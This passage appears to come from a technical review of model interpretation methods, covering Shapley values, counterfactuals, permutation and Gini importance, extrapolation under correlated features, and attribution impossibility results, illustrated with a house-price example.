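φⱼ = Σ [|K|! × (p − |K| − 1)! / p!] × [g(K ∪ {j}) − g(K)]

The sum runs over every set K of features that does not include j, where p is the total number of features and |K| is the number in K. The term g(K) is the prediction when the features in K have the values of the house in question and the others keep their reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in K change before j. With two features, each fraction is one half.

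To follow the four steps, the analyst chooses one or more reference cases, swaps in the house's own values one combination at a time, collects the predictions, and takes the weighted average of the differences. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so software usually uses a sample of them. Some faster versions, such as TreeSHAP, also use the model's internal structure.

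Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for Shapley values on the basis of a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that start from a base value and add an amount for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the base value and the amounts add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's amount does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

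The theorem applies only after someone has decided how to represent a missing feature. In the calculation above, a missing feature took its value from the house with 100 square metres and no garden. Another common choice is to average over all the houses in the data. The base value is then the town's average of 255, and the same house gets 95 for its area and 60 for its garden. The garden's amount is halved because half of the houses in the data have a garden. Both answers are correct Shapley values of the same prediction, so a Shapley value means little to a reader who does not know what the prediction was compared with.

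An older variant for linear models, described by Lundberg and Lee, retrains the model on every combination of features. This avoids choosing reference values, but it compares many models and so does not explain the one that made the prediction.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes two global versions of Shapley values. The first averages the absolute Shapley values over all cases, which gives 90 for area and 55 for the garden in the first town. The second, called Shapley effects, applies the Shapley idea to the variance of the predictions. In the town, it would divide the interaction's 1% equally between the two features, so the shares add up to 100% again.

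An owner may care more about changing a prediction than about dividing it up. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling people which different feature values would have led to a different result. To find such values, a program searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the desired prediction y′, and the second penalises distance from the actual case x. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. The four steps form a loop here because each prediction guides the next intervention.

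Suppose the owner of a house with 140 square metres and no garden, which the model values at 280, wants a prediction of at least 400. Adding a garden would raise it to 410. Enlarging the house to 200 square metres would raise it to exactly 400. Which of the two is the smaller change depends on the measure of distance. The one in the 2017 paper is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median. In the first town this is 40 for area and 0.5 for the garden. The 60 extra square metres therefore count as 1.5 and the garden as 2, so the extension is the "smaller" change, although it would make the house larger than any other in town. The formula also breaks down if slightly more than half the houses lack a garden, because the garden's deviation is then zero. Yes-or-no features need some other scale.

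*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several counterfactuals, because a single one may be of no use to them, for example if it involves something they cannot change. In one of the paper's examples, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. This is evidence that the network's predictions for those Black students depended on race. Race may still have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only one way to change the prediction.

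Nobody had to interpret the network's 941 weights to find this out.

### The claim that all interpretation is sensitivity analysis

Sobol indices date from 1990, well before most of the other methods described here. The *Position Paper* argues that machine learning has not given sensitivity analysis due credit, and cites several examples, including partial dependence and ablation analysis. Ablation analysis compares two configurations of a learning algorithm by changing one setting after another, and closely resembles the one-factor-at-a-time methods of sensitivity analysis. Machine learning researchers began measuring the importance of whole groups of features only recently, while sensitivity analysis has grouped inputs for decades. Both fields have worked on Shapley values. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues had noted a similar overlap with statistics in 2019, when they wrote that the "input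 gradient", a supposedly new tool from 2016, is essentially the marginal effect that statisticians had long used.

The figures from the first town support the complaint. The permutation importances were 16,400 for area and 6,250 for the garden. The total Sobol indices, before division by the total variance, are 8,200 and 3,125, exactly half as large. With squared loss, this is always the ratio if the features are independent and the model's errors average zero for every combination of feature values, so under these conditions the two scores measure the same thing.

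A 2018 survey by Guidotti and others listed sensitivity analysis as one of several ways to explain black boxes. Scholbeck and colleagues want proper credit for sensitivity analysis, but they also want to abandon the distinction between it and the other methods. The *Position Paper* describes machine learning as a system of connected functions. One turns data and settings into a model, another turns settings into an estimate of the model's error, and another turns a model and some data into an explanation. Every explanation, including a regression coefficient, then measures how some output in the system responds to some input.

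A shared framework would have practical benefits. In sensitivity analysis, analysts often screen out unimportant inputs with a method that needs little computation, then compute more demanding measures such as Sobol indices. One such screening method is the Morris method, which moves through the input space by changing one input at a time. Scholbeck and colleagues find much less discussion of such workflows in machine learning. Sensitivity analysis can also borrow from machine learning. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) applies ICE curves to engineering, and *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability* (2023) offers one measure for both fields.

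Other researchers have looked for common ground among explanation methods without calling them all sensitivity analysis. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) covers methods based on perturbation, gradients and model performance, using the kind of decomposition that underlies Sobol indices. The proposal to apply the term so broadly has not settled how people use it. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) still lists sensitivity analysis next to feature importance, as a way to check that a model's outputs remain stable when the data change.

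Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that every possible interpretation fits their framework. In *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes both papers, Scholbeck (2024) adds that the *Position Paper* is only a foundation for an exhaustive mathematical framework. The framework is also quite flexible. LIME, which trains a simple model on the predictions for altered inputs, fits the four steps of 2019 only because the training counts as aggregation. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) had listed altering the inputs and training a simple model as separate approaches that LIME combines.

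The distinction is still worth keeping, even though the case for shared credit and shared methods is convincing. Results from changed inputs depend on choices that the analyst makes outside the model. The slope of 2.25 depends on how many houses have gardens, and the garden's Shapley value was 120 or 60 depending on the reference, while the coefficients 2, 60 and 0.5 depend on neither. A single name for both kinds of result would make it harder for a reader who sees a strange result to tell whether to question the model or the cases that the analyst fed into it.

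Changing the inputs also cannot distinguish between models that always give the same predictions. This did not matter for the two versions of the house-price formula, which differed only in notation. But two large networks could make the same prediction for every input but compute it through different internal steps, and an engineer who wants to repair or modify one of them needs to know which steps it uses.

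Finally, the two approaches can be used to check each other because they go wrong in different ways. Someone who misreads the formula might miss the interaction, and someone who tests only small houses would miss it. In the first town, a garden adds 90 for a house of 60 square metres and 130 for one of 140. That is 40 more for 80 extra square metres, or 0.5 per square metre, which matches the formula.

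## The limits of sensitivity analysis

The first town has large and small houses both with and without gardens, so changing one feature always produced a realistic house. In most datasets, features are more closely related. For example, a model might predict prices from floor area and number of rooms. If an analyst shuffles the room counts, a house of 300 square metres may end up with one room and a flat of 30 square metres with nine. The model then has to extrapolate to homes unlike any in its training data, so the importance score partly reflects guesses.

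Shuffling one feature independently of the others can create impossible combinations of values. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Partial dependence and ICE curves have the same problem, as do Shapley values when the analyst swaps in feature values without regard to the other features.

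### A simulation with known answers

Real data can't show how much these guesses distort a score, because nobody knows the correct importance of each feature. Hooker and Mentch therefore generated data from a formula with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct ranking. The most important feature is x₁₀, followed by x₉, and the first five are tied for third place. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version of the data all the features are independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 while the remaining eight are independent. For each version, Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations and trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They ranked the features by permutation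 importance and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

Without correlation, all three models produced the correct ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regression still ranked all ten features correctly, as a theorem in the paper predicts. So the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model. The linear regression also extrapolates here, but it does so correctly because the true relationship is linear.

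More data does not fully correct the ranking errors caused by strongly correlated features. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation between the two caused them to be ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. On a scale where 10 is the most important feature, x₁ and x₂ should have had an average rank of 4, but under strong correlation their average rank never fell below 5.

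### Why forests and networks go wrong

A smaller simulation in the same paper shows the mechanism. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a 0.9 correlation with x₁. On a plot of the two features, the data form a band from the corner where both are low to the corner where both are high, leaving the other two corners nearly empty. Shuffling x₂ scatters the cases over the whole square, including those two corners.

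When both features are 0.9, the outcome is about 0.9, and it should stay the same if shuffling changes x₂ to 0.1. But the training data contain hardly any cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, and a tree can only predict the average of the training cases in a leaf. The leaf that covers this region therefore contains cases where both features are high or cases where both are low. If the tree separated these two groups by splitting on x₁, the leaf contains the high cases, and the prediction is close to 0.9. If the tree split on x₂, the leaf contains the low cases, and the prediction may be close to 0.1. The forest averages over both kinds of tree, so its prediction drops, and x₂ looks important.

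Trees split on a useless feature like x₂ because it is a good stand-in for x₁. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, point out that a tree's first split is chosen by evaluating each feature on its own. A feature that is merely correlated with an influential one can look just as useful. Forests also restrict each split to a random selection of features, so the influential feature is sometimes unavailable.

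With neural networks, the problem is instability. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the band than inside it. This variation is enough to raise the importance score, because any change in the predictions tends to increase the error.

Whether the inflated scores are wrong depends on what they are used for. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a revised version of the paper, distinguishes between auditing a model and learning about the process that generated the data. The high score of x₂ is accurate for an audit, because the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, but it is misleading as evidence about the outcome, which does not depend on x₂.

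In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) doubt that a higher score for correlated features is always a bias. In their simulation, a feature with a coefficient of zero had a correlation of about 0.79 with the outcome because it was correlated with three features that affected the outcome. In genetics, a high score for the neighbours of a causal variant may help researchers find the variant. But they also give examples where the extra importance produces false leads.

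### Keeping the altered cases realistic

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among similar cases. In the rooms example, an analyst would swap the number of rooms between houses of about the same size. Strobl and colleagues developed a version of this conditional permutation for random forests. For each tree, the algorithm divides the data into a grid at the values where the tree splits the related features. It then shuffles the feature of interest within each cell, measures the loss of accuracy, and averages the losses over all the trees.

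Strobl and colleagues tested conditional shuffling on twelve features, four of which were strongly correlated. With ordinary shuffling, the correlated features scored far too high. With conditional shuffling, correlated features with a coefficient of 5 scored about the same as uncorrelated features with a coefficient of −5. Correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high, though by much less than before. Conditional shuffling can't fully correct the scores because the trees are still more likely to split on correlated features.

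Knockoffs replace the shuffled values with an artificial copy of each feature. The copy has the same relationships with the other features but contains no further information about the outcome. Generating the copies requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which the analyst usually has to estimate.

Another option is to remove the feature, retrain the model and measure how much the error grows. This avoids predictions for impossible cases but requires retraining for each feature. Some analysts shuffle the feature before retraining instead of removing it, which keeps the number of features the same. Hooker and colleagues applied this to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling and quite low with retraining, probably because other features contain much of the same information.

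Retraining can produce too many false positives when analysts use it to test whether a feature matters at all. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but contained no information of their own about the outcome. A correct test at the usual 5% level would declare these features significant about 5% of the time. Shuffling and retraining did so far more often in many settings, while knockoffs kept the rate near 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend drawing realistic replacement values and then retraining.

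Accumulated local effects reduce extrapolation in effect curves by using short steps. Each ICE curve can also be drawn only over the range of values that is plausible for that case. Averaging these shortened curves would not soundly replace partial dependence, because different parts of the average would come from different cases, so the curve could show the effect of another feature.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted permutations that need neither retraining nor a random forest. Their main method first converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values end up in the tails. It then predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original scale. For example, a house of 300 square metres might get seven rooms instead of nine, but not just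 one room. Without the conversion to a normal scale, shuffling the errors can still produce values outside the range of the data.

They repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated the correct scores for comparison. With independent features, x₁ and x₂ should each score 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, they should each score only 0.033, less than the 0.044 of x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. Ordinary shuffling gave scores far from 0.033 for all three models. Compared with the independent case, their scores barely changed for the linear regression and the network, and rose for the forest. With restricted permutations, the scores for the regression and the network were very close to the correct ones, while those for the forest varied more.

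Unlike in the 2019 simulation, the network did not inflate the pair's importance, probably because it had learned the formula almost perfectly. Its average squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise. A network that has learned the correct linear formula can extrapolate as well as a linear regression.

The test also favours the new method, because the simulation links x₁ and x₂ through a Gaussian copula, a way of linking variables with a normal distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the method reproduces the distribution of the data when the features are linked this way. Two other scores they built from accumulated local effects did worse, as one gave a wrong ranking and the other rated x₁ and x₂ as if they were uncorrelated.

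Borgonovo and colleagues give a more dramatic example using data on Boston house values. They trained a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, which was more accurate on new cases than their network or forest. With ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots was the most important feature, with a score of about 220. Restricted permutations reduced the score to 0.72, but the knockoff version reduced it only to 54, so the score also depends on the choice of remedy. For one house with a predicted value of $6,000, the Shapley value for the property tax rate was $448,000. The calculation used altered houses with absurd predictions, including one of about minus a million dollars.

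In this example the regression extrapolated worst, although it had been the safe choice in the simulation. Its interaction terms multiply features, so an unusual combination can produce an enormous prediction. The forest was barely affected because it averages prices from the training data and so can't predict one outside their range.

### How conditioning changes the question

The correct score of x₁ fell from 0.167 to 0.033 although its coefficient stayed at 1. The formula uses x₁ as much as before, but x₁ adds little information once x₂ is known. Conditional permutation measures this additional information. Hooker and colleagues show that, for squared loss, conditional permutation and the retraining methods all estimate the same quantity, up to a constant factor. This quantity is how much the best possible prediction varies with the feature when all the other features stay the same.

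Strobl and colleagues describe ordinary and conditional shuffling as tests of different hypotheses. Ordinary shuffling preserves the data's distribution only if the feature is unrelated to both the outcome and all the other features, so a relationship with either can produce a high score. Conditional shuffling tests only whether the feature is related to the outcome among cases that are alike in the other features.

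In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the relationship disappears among patients who are equally ill. A model that predicts deaths could rely heavily on the complication rate if it lacked good data on how ill the patients were. Once it has such data, the complication rate adds almost nothing.

Conditional scores can't simply replace ordinary ones, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a model uses a house's floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet. Each column has a conditional importance of zero because the other determines it completely. An analyst who removed both columns on this evidence would lose the most important information about the house. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing or shuffling related features together and then retraining, because a pair's contribution can't be worked out from scores for single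 features.

An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs the ordinary score, or something close to it, even if income predicts postcode well. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another blood test needs the conditional score.

### What an attribution can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attributions can be useless for certain questions even if the analyst calculates them exactly. The theorem has two premises about the attribution method and two about the model.

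The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for some baseline cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's amount depends only on its own function. The usual Shapley values, known as SHAP, meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

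The feature must be able to vary around the case in question, and some baseline cases must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The kind of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't.

Under these premises, a feature's attribution does not constrain how the model behaves near the case. Suppose a model whose only feature is area predicts 200 for a house of 100 square metres, and its average prediction for the baseline houses is 150. Completeness fixes the attribution for area at 50. The prediction could rise or fall with area around 100 square metres, because the predictions for much larger or smaller houses can be set to keep the average at 150. The owner sees +50 either way and can't tell whether an extension would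 raise the predicted price.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to choose between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling model and the specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no such test can do better than this trade-off.

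The theorem covers two common uses of attributions: recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better prediction, and checking for spurious features, such as whether a model that diagnoses X-rays responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that a value of zero does not justify this conclusion.

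This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tasks concern small changes around a case, so they suit methods that examine only nearby inputs. SHAP measures something different, because it compares the case with a baseline that may be far away, but many people still use it for recourse.

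The alternative is to query the model directly. An owner who wants to know the effect of an extension can have the model predict for 105 and 110 square metres. For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough. They assume that the prediction can't change by more than L for each unit of the feature. If it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, it must also differ noticeably over a stretch around that point, and random queries will eventually land there. After n queries, the probability of detecting the change is

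1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If each query has a one in ten chance of success, 22 queries have a 90% chance of detecting the change. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its prediction. The number of queries needed grows quickly when there are several features. In an example with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90%.

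Querying the model directly is also sensitivity analysis, and the first few points of an ICE curve would be enough to answer the owner's question. The theorem therefore only limits what an analyst can learn from one number per feature, not from changing the inputs in general.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

Attribution methods often give different answers for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. They were less concerned about differences in the size of attributions than about differences in which features ranked highest or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

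Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, people either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

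*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and how they treat interactions, and shows that related features can cause it even in a model without interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are not real because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, treat missing features alike, and have no large sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks would count as a disagreement. By this standard, the garden's two Shapley values in the first town do not disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats it as a separate problem when the same method gives different attributions for two models with matching predictions.

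These checks explain many of the differences that Krishna and colleagues found, but they don't determine which quantity a data scientist should use. *XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement as a source of insight into the model, which can work when the reader knows what each method measures. In the ten-feature simulation, for example, the gap between the linear regression's two scores for x₁ correctly indicates that x₂ contains most of the same information.

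## When the two families agree and when they disagree

Reading the house-price formula and testing it on altered houses revealed the same interaction between area and garden. The two approaches are mathematically guaranteed to agree for linear and additive models, but they can give different answers for other models even when the analyst applies both correctly.

### Linear models

Take the house-price model without its interaction:

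price = 2 × area + 60 × garden

An extra square metre adds 2 to the price of any house, so every ICE curve for area has a slope of 2, and so does the partial dependence. Hooker and Mentch prove this for linear models fitted by least squares, along with a formula for permutation importance. With squared loss, the average importance over all possible shuffles is

PFI = 2 × βⱼ² × Var(xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and Var(xⱼ) is the feature's variance. Shuffling gives each house the value of a randomly chosen house, which changes the prediction by βⱼ times the difference between the two values. The average squared difference between two random draws is twice the variance. The errors that the model made before the shuffle drop out because least squares leaves them uncorrelated with the features.

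In the first town, area has a variance of 1,600 and the garden has a variance of 0.25. Their permutation importances are therefore 12,800 and 1,800, although the garden's coefficient is thirty times as large. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, as scikit-learn does, gives 80 and 30. The order is the same, but area's value is now 2.7 times the garden's instead of 7.1 times, because permutation importance squares the scaled coefficients.

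The formula also holds for correlated features, which is why the linear regression kept the correct ranking in the ten-feature simulation. Correlation can still change the coefficients. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) analyses two normally distributed features that have a variance of 1 and the same correlation τ with the outcome. If their correlation with each other is c, both have a coefficient of τ / (1 + c). With τ = 0.6, raising c from 0 to 0.9 lowers the coefficients from 0.6 to 0.32 and the importances from 0.72 to 0.20. A third, independent feature whose correlation with the outcome is only 0.4 has an importance of 0.32, so it then ranks above both. The two families agree throughout, but their ranking does not always follow the features' correlations with the outcome.

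Shapley values also reduce to coefficients. Lundberg and Lee show that, for independent features, the Shapley value in a linear model is

φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

A house of 140 square metres with a garden gets 2 × 40 = 80 for its area and 60 × 0.5 = 30 for its garden. Adding these amounts to the town's average prediction of 230 gives the prediction for this house, 340. The starting point has to be the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's formula starts from the model's intercept instead, and the amounts then add up to the prediction only if the features' average contributions sum to zero.

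Other attribution methods must agree when the model is linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear, in much the same sense as in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, and that give zero to a feature that never affects the output. In a linear model, every such method gives each feature its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The methods can differ on smooth nonlinear models, but under a further continuity condition, the possible difference shrinks as the model gets closer to linear.

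### Additive models

Most of these results carry over to additive models, which have a curve fⱼ for each feature instead of a coefficient. Partial dependence reproduces the curve, shifted up or down by a constant. Permutation importance becomes 2 × Var(fⱼ(xⱼ)), which Gregorutti and colleagues prove without assuming that the features are independent. They doubt that such a simple formula exists for non-additive models.

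Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the corresponding result for Shapley values. If the analyst fills in missing features from the whole dataset, ignoring their relationship with the known ones, the Shapley values of an additive model lie exactly on its centred curves, however strongly the features depend on one another. They also trained an additive model on travel data and ran standard Shapley software on it. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its abrupt steps.

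The result fails for dependent features if the analyst fills in missing values only from cases that match the known values. In the second town, where most large houses have gardens, knowing that a house has a garden then suggests that it is large. If house sizes are evenly spread, the house of 140 square metres with a garden gets 77 for its area and 33 for its garden, instead of 80 and 30. The model is the same, but some of the credit moves from area to garden because the two features are correlated.

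### Interactions

A simple product breaks the agreement:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂

Suppose the two features are independent and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The partial dependence on x₁ at the value v is v times the average of x₂, which is zero for every v. Both partial dependence plots are therefore flat, even though the formula depends on both features. Once its features are centred, the house-price model contains a term of this kind, 0.5 × (area − 100) × (garden − 0.5), which neither of its partial dependence plots shows.

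Other sensitivity methods do detect the product. As in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the ICE curves are steep even though their average is flat. Here they are lines with slope x₂. If the model predicts the outcome perfectly, shuffling either feature raises the average squared loss from 0 to 2.

Shapley values include interactions but do not show them separately. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a feature's Shapley value is its own term, plus half of every two-feature term it belongs to, a third of every three-feature term, and so on. For the house of 140 square metres with a garden in the first town, the centred terms are 90 for area, 55 for the garden and 10 for their interaction. Splitting the 10 equally gives the Shapley values calculated earlier, 95 for area and 60 for the garden.

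Models that work differently can therefore have the same Shapley values. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, the product x₁ × x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂) / 2 both predict 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. But lowering x₁ to 0 would reduce the product to 0 and the average only to 0.5. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel out. In the model x₁ − 2x₁x₂, with both features still at 1, x₁ has a Shapley value of 1 − 1 = 0, but lowering it to 0 would raise the prediction from −1 to 0.

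One remedy is to report the interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign amounts to groups of up to n features. If no term in the model involves more than n features, these amounts recover the model's terms. With n = 2, the values for the house are 90, 55 and 10. But the calculation needs every combination of features, and interactions among many features are hard to estimate. In a test with artificial checkerboard patterns and up to a million samples, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely but could only detect that a seven-feature one existed.

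They also measured how many features the terms of ordinary classifiers typically involve. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts the most common class among the k most similar training cases, had very large interactions, although it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. People can still follow one of its predictions by looking at the k cases, even though a breakdown of the model by feature would be hard to read.

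Redundant causes are another difficulty for methods that change one feature at a time. Suppose a model predicts 1 if A or B is true, and both are true. Anyone who reads the rule can see that either feature is enough, but changing only one of them leaves the prediction at 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this example to criticise two earlier methods of this kind, which would have rated both features irrelevant.

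Shapley values avoid the false zero by considering all combinations of the features. If the four combinations of A and B are equally likely, the average prediction is 3/4. Learning that one feature is true raises it to 1, and learning about the other then adds nothing, so each feature gets an average of 1/8. But the additive model 0.5 + 0.25A + 0.25B makes the same prediction for this case and also gives each feature 1/8, even though its prediction would fall to 0.75 if A alone became false, while the original rule's would stay at 1. The Shapley values correctly show that both features count, but only the rule or the predictions for the separate combinations show that either feature would be enough.

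Neural networks can have a continuous version of the same problem. In an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the output stays constant once two inputs add up to more than 1. The gradient is then zero for both inputs, so a gradient heatmap would leave both blank.

### Two importance scores from one forest

A random forest allows a direct comparison, since Breiman gave it one importance score from each family. The Gini importance comes from the splits in the trees. For two classes, the Gini impurity of a group of cases is

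2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of one class. It is 0 if all the cases belong to the same class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. Suppose a split divides ten cases, five from each class, into two groups of five, one with four cases of the first class and the other with one. The impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, so the split earns its feature 0.18. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, define a feature's Gini importance as the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, divided by the number of trees. Software usually gives more weight to splits that more cases reach.

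The calculation needs no altered inputs and no new predictions, so it takes almost no computing time. Permutation importance takes longer, because the algorithm has to run each tree again on shuffled out-of-bag cases, which are the cases left out of that tree's training data.

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested both scores on 120 generated observations with a random yes-or-no outcome and five predictors unrelated to it. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair score should rate all five equally. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous predictor and those with many categories.

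The cause is the number of splits available. A tree can divide two categories into two groups in only one way, but 20 categories in 524,287 ways. With so many options, some split will separate the training cases well by chance, which raises the feature's importance score.

The permutation scores averaged close to zero for all five predictors, as they should, but the scores for the predictor with 20 categories varied most from run to run. An analyst normally has only one dataset, so they could easily get a high score for this predictor by luck. Strobl and colleagues obtained reliable permutation scores by using a kind of tree that does not favour features with many possible splits, and by drawing each tree's training cases without replacement.

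The bias can also hide a real effect. In *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Loecher (2020) repeated the simulation with an outcome whose probability was 35% in one category of the two-category predictor and 65% in the other. This predictor had the lowest average Gini importance of the five. Loecher also added passenger ID to age, sex and ticket class as predictors in the Titanic data. The ID ranked third by Gini importance, even after Loecher shuffled it, while permutation importance correctly showed it to be irrelevant.

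Loecher traces the problem to the choice of data rather than to component analysis itself. The Gini importance scores a split by how well it separates the same cases the algorithm used to choose it. Loecher instead scores the splits on out-of-bag cases, and some versions of this score are unbiased, even though they still come from the structure of the trees. For example, the forest often split on the passenger ID, but those splits were useless for new passengers.

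Nembrini and colleagues correct the Gini importance in another way. At each split, the candidates include the real features and copies whose values have been shuffled among the cases. A copy has as many categories as the original but no connection with the outcome, so any impurity reduction it achieves is due to chance. The algorithm subtracts these reductions from the original feature's score. An earlier version by Sandri and Zuccolotto added the copies to the dataset and repeated the training, up to 300 times on real data. The newer version needs only one forest and takes little longer than computing the uncorrected score. It combines the two families, since it calculates importance from the splits but uses shuffled inputs to correct it.

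Permutation importance can also be biased, depending on the software. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) used an option in the R package ranger that sorts a feature's categories by their relationship with the outcome before training. The sorting uses all the cases, including those that later serve as out-of-bag cases, so the out-of-bag cases no longer provide an independent test. A meaningless feature with many categories then appears to predict the outcome even in these cases, and shuffling the feature destroys the apparent relationship. Müller and colleagues found that the permutation scores of such features were too high on average.

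### Equally good models with different insides

So far each comparison has concerned a single model, but the same data often allow several models that predict about equally well and work differently inside. This is called the Rashomon effect, and it tends to occur when features contain the same information.

Suppose two features are identical in the data, so that x₁ = x₂ in every case, and the outcome equals both. Consider two models:

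Model A: f(x) = x₁

Model B: f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂

Both models predict every case perfectly. The two features have coefficients of 1 and 0 in model A, and 10 and −9 in model B. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12, and the formulas above give the sensitivity scores.

| Score for x₁ and x₂ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of partial dependence | 1 and 0 | 10 and −9 |
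| Permutation importance | 0.17 and 0 | 16.7 and 13.5 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The two families agree about each model. An analyst who reads the coefficients of model B and one who shuffles its inputs will both conclude that it depends heavily on x₁ and x₂, in opposite directions. They are right about model B, but there is no reason in the data to prefer it to model A, because any model of the form a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂ would do equally well.

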